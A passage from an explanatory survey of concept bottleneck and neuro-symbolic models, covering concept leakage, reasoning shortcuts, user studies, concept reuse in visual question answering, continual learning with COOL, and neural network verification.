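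High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also stresses. The paper proposes a test that ranks the concepts by how closely their annotated values correlate with the label. A simple classifier then predicts the label, first from the least relevant concepts alone, then with the others added one at a time. The learned scores are leaking if they predict the label better than the annotations do. This test requires concept annotations, but only on a test set.

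Not everyone wants to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage between concepts from leakage about the task, and notes that restricting a model to its named concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. In the experiment with the missing concept, leakage raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.999. Accepting leakage is reasonable for someone who only wants correct labels, but someone who wants to know why the model chose a label would be better served by a longer list of concepts, or by an unnamed output listed as "other" in the explanation.

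Hand-written rules are less prone to this kind of leakage because they have no weights that could be trained to treat 0.95 and 0.85 as signs of different species. This is an advantage of neuro-symbolic predictors over bottleneck models, but it does not help prevent reasoning shortcuts.

### When the model learns both concepts and rules

Koh and colleagues had annotations for every attribute. Without them, a model that learns its inference layer as well as its concepts can go wrong in more ways than a model with fixed rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case.

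They first had to decide what counts as correct. If nobody annotates the concepts, the model's outputs have no names, and it doesn't matter whether output 1 stands for wings or beaks as long as someone can work out which it is. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and one-to-one renaming, and if its inference layer reverses those changes before applying the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other combination of concepts and inference layer that predicts the training labels perfectly. The number of deterministic ones is

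(pairs of concept mapping and rule that fit all the training labels) − (pairs with the intended semantics)

A small example shows why the alternatives multiply. The input is two handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the label indicates whether their sum is odd. The same extractor processes both digits, and the training data contain all nine pairs.

If the rule is given, six readings fit. In four of them, 1 counts as 1 while 0 and 2 can each count as either 0 or 2. In the other two, 0 and 2 both count as 1 while 1 counts as 0 or 2. One of the six is correct, so the other five are shortcuts.

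If the model learns the rule, it learns a table with nine entries, one for each pair of predicted values, and each entry is "odd" or "even". There are now six ways for the extractor to give 0 and 2 the same value and 1 a different one. Each way uses only four entries of the table. The other five can each be "odd" or "even", which allows 2⁵ = 32 tables and therefore 6 × 32 = 192 joint shortcuts. Another six solutions give all three digits different values, but they only rename the digits, so they have the intended semantics. For a slightly larger range of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a given rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

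The digit-addition theorem about correct labels and correct concepts also applies here. Under the same main assumptions, if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. Digit addition has no such shortcuts when one extractor reads both digits and the training data contain all pairs. If the extractor gave two different digits the same predicted value, the model would predict the same sum for both when adding any third digit, but the true sums differ. So the extractor has to distinguish all ten digits, and the labels then determine the whole table of sums.

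Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on labels alone. The table compares DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, with a concept bottleneck model that had to learn them. In Clevr, a logical formula sorts computer-generated images of simple objects into three classes. All scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
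| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Whether the sum is odd | DeepProbLog | 99 | 43 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 99 | 25 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 69 | 44 | – |
| | Concept bottleneck | 62 | 43 | 42 |

The bottleneck model learned both the digits and the rule on addition, where the theorem applies. Both models learned poor concepts on the other tasks. The correct rules helped a lot with odd and even sums but barely changed the concepts learned on the driving images of BDD-OIA.

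To score a learned rule, Bortolotti and colleagues matched the annotated concepts to the model's outputs, fed them into the inference layer and checked the resulting labels. This has the same effect as a person correcting every concept by hand. On Clevr, the bottleneck model predicted the labels almost perfectly from its own concepts but almost never got them right from the correct ones, so a user who fixed all its concept mistakes would usually turn a correct label into a wrong one. The small example suggests that this happens because the correct concepts can lead to table entries that training never used.

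Joint shortcuts also fail on unfamiliar combinations. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, and the training data left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit such data by treating even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives 1 for odd–even pairs and 0 for pairs of the same kind, but −1 for the missing pairs, which is not a valid answer. The trained bottleneck model scored 99 on familiar pairs and 1 on the missing ones. Annotating all the digits raised the score on the missing pairs to 40. That score reached 97 only when the training also included examples of the correct rule applied to the correct digits.

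This last experiment matters for the bird models, which have annotated attributes. Annotations can teach an extractor what each attribute means, but they don't determine the weights if some attributes nearly always occur together. If every species with a striped chest in the training data also had a brown back, the model could rely on either, and its explanation might emphasise the back even though a bird expert would look at the chest. For models without annotations, easier remedies did little. Training the model to reconstruct its input or to use a wider range of concepts did not improve the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered versions of an image similar concepts, stopped the model from merging different digits but did not make the learned rule correct.

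### Do named concepts help people?

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations based on concepts help people predict a model's output. The literature review in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found they did, and that they also helped people, to some extent, judge outputs critically. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which such explanations did worse than expected at helping people predict a model's output and at revealing its biases. It also cites a finding that people prefer to see at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the CUB models.

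Bogani and colleagues ran the largest of the studies described here, with two tasks and 705 participants after exclusions. In one task, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Savannah or a Le Conte's sparrow. The models used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The experimenters chose photographs in which all six bird concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand, which avoids the problem with CUB's majority votes.

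Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model had got eight of these right and two wrong. The experimenters randomly gave each person one of four kinds of help.

| Help from the model | Emails: accuracy | Sparrows: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

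For sparrows, showing the concepts raised accuracy by nine or ten points over no help. Both gains were statistically significant, unlike the six-point gain from the label alone. However, the comparison with the label alone isolates the value of the concepts, and those differences of two to four points were not significant in either task. The model alone would have scored 80%, so people working with it did only slightly better than if they had always accepted its answer.

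When the email model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label. The difference was just significant (p = 0.047) and is the clearest sign in the study that concepts can expose mistakes. There was no similar result in the sparrow task. The reported averages imply that, when the model was wrong, people were right about 69% of the time without help, 55% with the label, 50% with the label and fixed concepts, and 60% when they could change the concepts. None of these differences was significant, and each person saw only two such photographs, but the results give no reason to think that showing the concepts protected people from the model's mistakes about birds.

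People were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones; for emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Their answers were right for 88% of the sparrow photographs where they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, changing concepts made no difference to how often they were right.

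About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. When these people were excluded, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that people benefit if they find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. The evidence for active use is weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison, because more motivated people may have been more likely to use the controls. They acknowledge this but doubt that motivation explains the whole effect, because excluding participants who never changed concepts did not improve the results for emails.

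Furby and colleagues had tested corrections a year earlier in two smaller studies. In one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards. Showing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The overall improvement was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Letting people change the concepts brought no significant further gain, but with only 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

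In the other study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from ten images each. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and those who did not 78.0%. Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they changed concepts and 81.8% of the time on images where they did not. The model was right on 70% of the images, and Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts helped doctors trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. But doctors may have changed concepts when they already disagreed with the model.

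Furby and colleagues also repeated the test by Koh and colleagues with these real corrections. The doctors' changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but did not improve the model's diagnoses. The blackjack players' corrections helped the less accurate model or left it unchanged, and made the more accurate one worse. People sometimes moved a slider to see what would happen rather than to correct a concept. Furby and colleagues also suggest that the models weighted concepts differently than people would.

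Correcting concepts also seems to have affected trust. In both of Bogani and colleagues' tasks, people who had changed concepts were less confident that the model could outperform a human novice than people who saw only its label, although overall trust did not differ significantly. Lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong one time in five. In the blackjack study, by contrast, people agreed with the model more after changing its concepts, and Furby and colleagues warn that this can lead to too much trust.

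Both sets of experiments used models with learned inference layers, so they do not directly test predictors with hand-written rules. User studies seem to be uncommon in neuro-symbolic research, as the review by Michel--Delétie and Sarker suggested. Hand-written rules might make corrections more useful, because a user who changes "pedestrian" to "yes" can read in the rule that the car must stop. The effect of changing "striped chest" depends on weights that few users would examine. Hand-written rules would not help with errors that users cannot see. In the sparrow study, the people who could change the concepts left two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged, even though they could compare them with a clear photograph.

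## Reusing concepts to answer new questions about images

The bird models use their attributes for only one task, choosing a species. Answering questions about images is a better test of reuse because every question is in effect a new rule. For example, "How many red cubes are there?" and "What is left of the red cube?" use the concepts "red" and "cube" in different ways.

Much of this research uses CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, balls and cylinders of different colours, sizes and materials. It has 70,000 training images and about ten questions for each.

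### From a question to a program

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with three parts. A vision network, helped by a pretrained object detector, converts each object into a list of numbers. A second network, the parser, translates the question into a short program. An executor then runs the program using operations the researchers wrote by hand, such as filtering and counting.

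Each concept is a learned vector. To decide whether an object is red, the model applies a learned colour operator to the object, which extracts the information relevant to colour, and compares the result with the vector for "red":

P(object is red) = σ((similarity − γ) / τ)

Here the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, γ and τ are constants, and σ converts any number into a probability. Relations such as "left of" work the same way on pairs of objects.

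One of the paper's examples is the question "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?" The parser turns it into nested operations, which the executor runs from the inside out:

query colour (filter cube (relate right (filter red matte (scene))))

Suppose a scene contains a red matte ball with a blue cube and a green cylinder to its right. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the program answers the question step by step.

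| Step | Red ball | Blue cube | Green cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with all objects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep red matte objects | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Choose one object | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Find what is to its right | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Keep cubes | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Choose one object | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A filter sets each object's value to the smaller of its current value and its probability of having the concept. "The red matte object" implies that there is only one, so the executor rescales the values to add up to 1, in proportion to each object's odds. To find what is to the right of that object, it considers each object as a possible reference point and weights the results by these values. It then reads the colour of the chosen object and answers "blue".

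The executor uses only ordinary arithmetic, so training can use an error in the answer to correct "red", "right", "cube" and "blue" all at once. The parser learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 if its program gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A wrong program can earn the reward by luck. In some scenes, the red object left of the ball is also the red object left of the cube, so a program that substitutes one for the other still gives the right answer. Such programs fail in other scenes, so training gradually gives them less weight.

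The order of training matters. The model starts with simple questions about scenes with at most three objects, then learns relations, and finally trains on the full range of questions. When Mao and colleagues did not increase the number of objects gradually, the vision network did little better than guessing. Joint training of the vision network and parser failed to converge unless the questions became more complex gradually.

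The program also makes some mistakes easy to find. In one example, the executor stopped because it could not find a blue metal cylinder. The model's predictions showed that it had classified the cylinder as rubber.

### Accuracy and training data

The concept learner needed far fewer images than the other models. The table compares it with MAC, a network that attends to parts of the question and image in several steps, and TbD, which assembles a network from trained modules according to a program.

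| Model | 10% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| MAC | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 54.2% | 99.1% |

When trained on all the images, the three models are almost equally accurate. But TbD's parser learned from 700,000 annotated programs, while the concept learner needed none. Mao and colleagues attribute the concept learner's advantage on small datasets to its fixed operations. It has to learn what the words refer to and how to translate questions, while the other models also have to learn how to count.

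The concept learner did receive some extra annotation, since its object detector had trained on 4,000 generated CLEVR images with a box around each object. Giving MAC and TbD features of the separate objects did not help them. With 10% of the images, their accuracy fell to 51.2% and 52.6%, though Mao and colleagues think this is partly because the two models' architectures are poorly suited to such input.

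For grounding, concept accuracy matters more than answer accuracy. The model identified about 99% of colours, shapes, sizes and materials correctly, although nobody had labelled these properties on individual objects for training. It was less accurate on spatial relations.

### What each transfer test reused

A model can reuse its concepts, its reasoning module or both. A test in which the model keeps its concepts and learns to parse a new kind of sentence shows whether the concepts carry over. If the model keeps the reasoning module but relearns all its concepts, the test shows only that the module is general. The table applies this distinction to four tests by Mao and colleagues.

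| New situation | Reused | Trained on the new situation | Concept learner | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More objects and longer questions | Concepts and reasoning | Nothing | 98.8% | TbD: 91.9% |
| Cubes and cylinders with swapped colours | Concepts and reasoning | Nothing | 98.9% | – |
| A new colour, purple | Other concepts and reasoning | Vision network, on 100 images | 93.9% | IEP: 89.3% |
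| Matching captions to images | Concepts | Parser | 97.0% | Ordinary network: 68.9% |

IEP is another network built from modules. All the models in the test with purple used a parser already trained on the full dataset.

The first result is the strongest evidence for reuse. The model learned from scenes with fewer than six objects and from short programs. It scored 98.9% on these and only 0.1 points less on larger scenes and longer programs, while TbD lost 6.9 points. However, the parsers of both models had trained on the full dataset, including its long questions. The test shows that concepts still work in larger scenes and longer programs, but not that a model can learn to understand long questions from short ones.

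The test with swapped colours is weaker evidence than its score makes it seem. In the training scenes, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, while cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. The test scenes reverse this. Mao and colleagues report that a model that learns its concepts directly from the training scenes starts to classify shapes by their colours and does poorly on the test. They reached 98.9% by pretraining the colour and shape operators and then freezing them, so the model learned only the concept vectors and the parser from the training scenes. This shows that separate operators for colour and shape help once a model has them. But if the pretraining images included red cubes, the combinations in the test were not entirely new to the model.

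Learning purple cost about five points compared with ordinary CLEVR questions, even after training on 100 new images. (Learning many tasks one after another brings further difficulties, which the next case covers.)

In the caption test, the model decided whether a sentence such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" was true of an image. Only the parser was new and the concepts stayed fixed, so the model reused its concepts in another task. TbD could handle only some of these captions, because its programs required the second object to be unique. On those captions, TbD with a new parser scored 97.0% and the concept learner scored 96.9%. The concept learner's advantage was that it could handle all the captions.

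### Does a modular design generalise on its own?

TbD and IEP are neural module networks. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) explain in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* that operations in a module network, such as comparing two objects, are themselves trained networks, whereas the concept learner has fixed operations and learns only what each concept responds to. Module networks are therefore useful for testing how much of the benefit comes from dividing a task into parts.

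In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested whether models could answer questions about familiar objects in unfamiliar pairs. Each image showed five letters or digits, and each question asked whether one character was left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, and the test questions used all the other pairs. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

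| Model | 1 partner | 2 partners | 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 13.7 | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Module network that learns which words its modules use | 27.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

A module network with a suitable fixed structure made almost no errors on new pairs of characters, even when training had paired each character with only one other. Two of its modules each looked for one character, and a third compared their positions. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same modules in a chain, the network did barely better than guessing on new pairs, although it learned the task with little trouble when its training included every pair.

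They also let some networks choose between the two structures. With one partner, networks that started with a 10% chance of using the good structure usually ended up using the chain, with error rates of 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module. Those that started with a 90% chance kept the good structure and had error rates below 1%. Modularity helped a great deal here, but only when the researchers supplied most of the right structure.

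In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) gave their networks the correct programs and varied how the modules divided the work. One task used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and lighting. Accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations, but could be very low on new ones if training had covered few combinations. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help.

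D'Amario and colleagues also used the CLEVR test with swapped colours. A leading module network's accuracy fell from 98.0% on familiar combinations to 73.2% on new ones. On questions about an object's shape, it was right only 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three shapes. The network had evidently learned to rely on colour to recognise shapes, even though it had the correct program for every question.

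Separate image-processing layers for colour, shape and other groups of tasks raised the overall score to 77.3% and the score for shape questions to 52%, but lowered accuracy on familiar combinations to 94.4%. In the digit experiments, giving every subtask its own module worked less well than grouping related ones. The concept learner similarly uses separate operators for colour and shape, but these results suggest that separation alone does not solve the problem if the training scenes always link the two.

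*Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (2022) found a similar limit in gSCAN, a benchmark for following written instructions. It reports that adding 150 adverbs to the original four was not enough for an ordinary network to generalise. A modular network could use the extra examples, but only for tests that resembled them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still describes better generalisation through modularity as a hypothesis with encouraging results in structured settings, which seems a fair description of the evidence here.

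### One reasoning module for several domains

The concept learner's programs use a small language designed for CLEVR. *What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with first-order logic in a system called LEFT. The language model GPT-3.5 translates each question or instruction into logic. When the translation contains a new concept, LEFT creates a small network for it and trains that network on data from the domain. The same executor runs the logic in every domain.

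The table compares LEFT with the best earlier neuro-symbolic system and the best end-to-end network, which has no separate reasoning stage. The robot scores are average rewards, and the others are accuracies.

| Domain | LEFT | Earlier neuro-symbolic system | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about CLEVR images | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Finding objects in 3D scenes | 62.0 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
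| Questions about human motion | 58.2 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Packing objects with a robot | 79.3 | 79.7 | 70.8 |

LEFT roughly matches systems that researchers built separately for each domain, which is good evidence that its reasoning module is general. It is not evidence that the concepts are general, because LEFT learns them afresh in each domain. For example, LEFT uses the same symbol "left" for images and 3D scenes but recognises the relation with a different network in each.

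Three further tests did involve reusing concepts. Hsu and colleagues trained LEFT on ordinary CLEVR questions and then gave it new tasks without further training: finding a described object, solving a puzzle about several objects, and working out which object would complete a pattern and whether the scene contains it. Each test had 100 examples.

| New task | LEFT, correct programs | LEFT, GPT-3.5's programs | Best comparison model |
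|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 100% | 94% | 35% |
| Solving a puzzle | 92% | 75% | 57% |
| Completing a pattern | 100% | 87% | 52% |

Testing LEFT with correct programs separates errors in its concepts from errors in translation. With those programs, the concepts carried over without error in two of the tasks. In the puzzles, GPT-3.5's translations accounted for 17 of the 25 points that LEFT lost. The comparison with other models is less informative because LEFT had the advantage of training on this kind of image, while the others were general-purpose systems from 2023 that had not trained on CLEVR.

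Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu generalise from such systems to argue for building agents around a shared vocabulary of concepts. They claim that such agents can learn from less data, handle new combinations, add concepts over time, and transfer concepts to new tasks without retraining. They reason that the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of objects and properties, so no dataset can cover them all. An agent could instead learn "orange" from photographs and "push" from robot demonstrations, then combine the two to push an orange object.

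In this proposal, a concept consists of parameters, a program and neural representations. The concept "orange" takes one object as its parameter and checks it against a learned vector. An action such as "put left of" also has a precondition (the robot is holding the object), a result (the object is to the left of the other one) and a learned controller that moves the robot. Because the result uses the existing concept "left of", the action can build on what the agent has already learned.

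One robot system reused visual concepts learned from images and learned only the movements from scratch. But researchers have mostly built such systems in isolation, with little knowledge shared between them, and many systems depend on a language designed in advance. Revising a concept that turns out to be wrong is also an open problem. A shared library of concepts is therefore still mostly a goal for future work.

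### Photographs and real rooms

The evidence for reuse is much weaker outside artificial scenes. Mao and colleagues also trained their concept learner on about 63,500 photographs from VQS, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on particular parts of an image. The model chose among 18 possible answers and did about as well as MAC and a simpler network. The experiment tested whether the design works on natural images, but not whether concepts transfer, because the model learned new concepts for these photographs.

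In one of these photographs, the model answered the question correctly but located a dish instead of the cake. One example does not show whether the model made this mistake consistently.

LEFT's 3D test used scans of real rooms. Hsu and colleagues report that LEFT reached 41.0% accuracy with 0.5% of the training data, against 17.2% for the best end-to-end network. With all the data, the best end-to-end network scored five points higher than LEFT, though it had to distinguish fewer categories of object. LEFT's advantage in data efficiency therefore extends to real scenes, but its advantage in final accuracy does not.

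Those descriptions came from templates. On descriptions that people wrote, LEFT scored 48.5%, compared with 43.0% for an end-to-end network and 52.6% for an earlier neuro-symbolic system with prompts made for this task. An end-to-end network also beat LEFT on questions that people wrote about CLEVR scenes, possibly because LEFT has to learn "front" and "in front of" separately, as unrelated concepts.

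### Why varied questions may help with grounding

The concept learner got about 99% of object properties right on CLEVR, which is surprising given the earlier results on reasoning shortcuts. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to sort similar images with one fixed formula, it scored 99 on labels but only 25 on concepts. One likely reason for the difference is that the concept learner's questions use the concepts in many different ways.

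For example, suppose each image contains one object, which is red or green and is a cube or a ball. All four combinations of color and shape occur in training, and an unrestricted extractor can map each to any other. The table counts the mappings that give correct answers.

| Questions in training | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| "Is there a red cube?" | 27 |
| The same, plus "Is there anything red?" | 4 |
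| Both, plus "Is there a cube?" | 1 |

The first question has the same structure as the stop rule for cars. It separates the red cube from the other three objects, but the model can still confuse those three with one another. The other two questions rule out every mapping except the correct one. Marconato and colleagues list training on several tasks at once among the ways to prevent shortcuts, and combining sums and products helped with digits for the same reason.

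Some CLEVR questions provide even more supervision, because their answers are names of concepts. If a scene has one cylinder and the answer to "What colour is the cylinder?" is "red", that labels the cylinder's colour for any model that can find the cylinder. A model that swapped "red" and "green" would get the question wrong. This comes close to concept supervision, so the claim that the concept learner needs no annotated concepts is true but slightly understates the supervision the learner receives. For photographs, someone still has to write the questions and answers.

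Mao and colleagues noticed that CLEVR's questions never used a spatial relation without also filtering the result by some property, and that this made "left" harder to learn. They therefore added questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", but they do not report how much these improved learning of the concept.

The experiments with letters and digits give better measurements of the effect of variety. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the training set at one million examples while increasing the number of partners for each character. For the module network that learned which words to use, going from one partner to two reduced the average error from 27.2% to 2.8%, so the improvement came from variety, not more data. But the experiment measured answers to new questions and did not directly check what each module recognised.

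None of these studies compared the accuracy of a model's concepts after training on few kinds of question with their accuracy after training on many. The comparison with DeepProbLog is only suggestive, because the concept learner had an object detector and a planned sequence of lessons, and its concept accuracy was measured differently. A controlled test would keep these fixed and change only the range of questions used in training.

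Varied questions also can't make up for missing combinations in the images. If every red object in the small example is a cube and every green one is a ball, a model can answer all three questions by looking only at colour. It will then call a red ball a cube, as the CLEVR models did when the colours were swapped. Adding a few images of red balls and green cubes could correct this.

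## Carrying concepts into later tasks, verification and safety shields

Systems that answer questions about images mostly reuse concepts within one round of training. Engineers would also like to reuse a trained extractor later, for example to teach it further tasks, prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, or block an agent's dangerous actions. As in the ambulance example, all three uses depend on the learned concepts matching their names.

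### Learning tasks one after another

In continual learning, a model usually cannot keep all the data from earlier tasks, and networks tend to forget those tasks as they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for neuro-symbolic predictors. In their setting, the data and the rules may change from task to task, but each concept keeps its meaning. Only the data change in the three task sequences they built for their experiments, so the results show whether models retain concepts when the inputs change, and are less direct evidence about what happens when the rules change.

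The first sequence has nine digit-addition tasks. The first task contains pairs that sum to 0 or 1, the second contains pairs that sum to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 and 17, so small digits disappear from the later tasks. Marconato and colleagues designed this sequence to rule out reasoning shortcuts. They compared DeepProbLog, trained on sums alone, with a concept bottleneck model that had to learn addition but received the correct digits for 10% of the examples.

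They combined both models with standard methods against forgetting. Some discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and others keep the new model's outputs close to the old one's. Replay methods store a small number of old examples, here 1,000, and mix them into later training. Experience replay keeps their labels, while dark experience replay (DER) keeps the scores the old model gave them. The table shows average accuracy on all nine tasks after training on the last one.

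| Method | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Bottleneck: sums | Bottleneck: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| Experience replay | 44.3% | 62.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% |
| DER | 68.3% | 81.3% | 18.6% | 53.1% |

When trained on all the tasks at once, both models got about 96% of the sums right. When they were trained on the tasks one after another, the addition rule made a large difference, because later training cannot change the rule in DeepProbLog but can make the bottleneck model worse at adding. Forgetting is usually greatest in a network's last layers. This is good evidence for the reuse claim in a case where correct sums determine the digits.

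### Correct labels that hide wrong concepts

The second sequence has two tasks. The first task contains four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8), and the second contains all sums of odd digits. The four sums are not enough to determine the five even digits. If a model reads a 4 as some number a, it must read a 6 as 10 − a, a 0 as a − 4, an 8 as 12 − a and a 2 as a − 2 to get the sums right. These are all single digits for any a from 4 to 9, so six readings fit the sums, and only a = 4 is correct.

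Training often produced models with a = 9, which Marconato and colleagues attribute to the similarity between a handwritten 4 and a 9. Such a model reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. It gets every sum in the first task right, but it gives 6 for 0 + 1. Among the pairs that appear in neither task, it gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right, about 6% of them, because the two errors cancel.

The third sequence uses computer-generated images of two objects, and the label indicates whether they have the same shape, the same colour, both or neither. There are ten shapes and ten colours, and each of the five tasks uses two of each that appear in no other task. A model has to distinguish red from grey in the first task and green from blue in the second, but it never has to distinguish red from green, so it can use one output for both. For colours alone, 90⁵ mappings from colours to outputs (about 5.9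 billion) get every label right, and fewer than one in a thousand of them keep all ten colours apart.

Replaying old examples with their labels does not prevent this, because the model can still predict the correct label for an old image of a red and a grey object by giving the two colours any two different outputs.

### COOL

Marconato and colleagues propose a method called COOL, short for concept-level continual learning. For each stored example, it keeps the concept probabilities that the old model predicted, and it adds a penalty to later training:

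penalty = α × KL(new concept prediction ‖ stored concept prediction) − β × ln P(stored label)

The average is over the stored examples, and α and β set the weight of each part. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the old model gave an object a 0.9 chance of being red and 0.1 of being grey. If the new model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. This penalty applies even if the new model's label is still correct.

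A theorem in the paper justifies storing concepts. If the old model did well on the earlier tasks and the new model's concept predictions stay close to the old ones on that data, the new model also does well on those tasks, whatever their rules. But rehearsal also preserves wrong concepts, so COOL needs some concept supervision in each task unless the data already rule out shortcuts.

The table compares COOL with DER++, a version of DER that also stores the true labels. "New" is label accuracy on combinations that appeared in none of the tasks.

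| Annotated examples | Method | Digits: labels | Digits: concepts | Digits: new | Objects: labels | Objects: concepts | Objects: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DER++ | 36.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85.5% | 11.1% | 23.2% |
| None | COOL | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| 1% | DER++ | 76.8% | 49.0% | 5.9% | 83.0% | 20.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | COOL | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |
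| 10% | DER++ | 82.1% | 49.4% | 5.0% | 81.3% | 20.1% | 28.4% |
| 10% | COOL | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% | 85.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

Without annotations, DER++ labelled 85.5% of the object images correctly but only 23.2% of the new combinations. Its concept score of 11.1% is less informative, because that training does not specify which output should be called "red", whereas the score on new combinations does not depend on names. The correct answer for every new combination is "neither". A model that used only two outputs for colour and two for shape would give that answer about a quarter of the time, which is close to what the replay methods scored.

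Annotations did little to improve DER++. With 10% of the digits annotated, its concept score was 49.4% and its score on new pairs was 5.0%, almost exactly as expected from a model that classifies the odd digits correctly and uses a = 9 for the even ones. On objects, its concept score was about 20%, which is what a model would get if it retained only one of the five tasks. According to Marconato and colleagues, such models learn good concepts from the annotations and then corrupt them while fitting the next task.

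COOL needed few annotations, about 30 examples per task for digits and 12 for objects. It still misclassified about a fifth of the digits, and it got fewer sums right than DER++ on the two digit tasks themselves. As on BDD-OIA, choosing by label accuracy would favour the wrong model, because DER++ fails on 95% of new pairs.

On the first digit sequence, which has no shortcuts, COOL helped without any annotations. Its final accuracy on sums was 71.9%, only slightly above DER's 68.3%. But before training on each next task, its accuracy on that task was 83 points higher than an untrained network's, compared with 45 points higher for DER.

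The failures on new combinations occurred on test sets used as a proxy for a future task. Marconato and colleagues did not train a model on another task with a different rule using these concepts.

### Proving that a car stops

A formal proof covers every possible input, including untested ones. Engineers can prove some properties of ordinary networks, for example that small changes to a particular image never change its label. Proving that a car stops for pedestrians is harder, because pedestrians have no simple definition in pixels.

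Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second network in place of the definition. Their example is a stop sign, but the property has the same form for a pedestrian:

for every image x: if g(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "brake"

Here f is the network that drives the car, and g, the specification network, is a trained pedestrian detector. To check that f brakes whenever g reports a pedestrian, the verifier writes every neuron of both networks as an equation and adds the condition that g reports a pedestrian and f does not brake. It then searches for an image that satisfies all of these constraints. Any such image is a counterexample. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property is proved.

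In an invented example, the only input is x, the brightness of one patch of the image, from 0 to 1. The detector g reports a pedestrian when x is above 0.6, and f brakes when x is above 0.5. A counterexample would need x > 0.6 and x ≤ 0.5, which is impossible, so f always brakes when g reports a pedestrian. If a pedestrian in dark clothes gives the patch a brightness of 0.4, g misses the pedestrian and the car does not brake. The proof is still correct, because it covers only cases where g reports a pedestrian.

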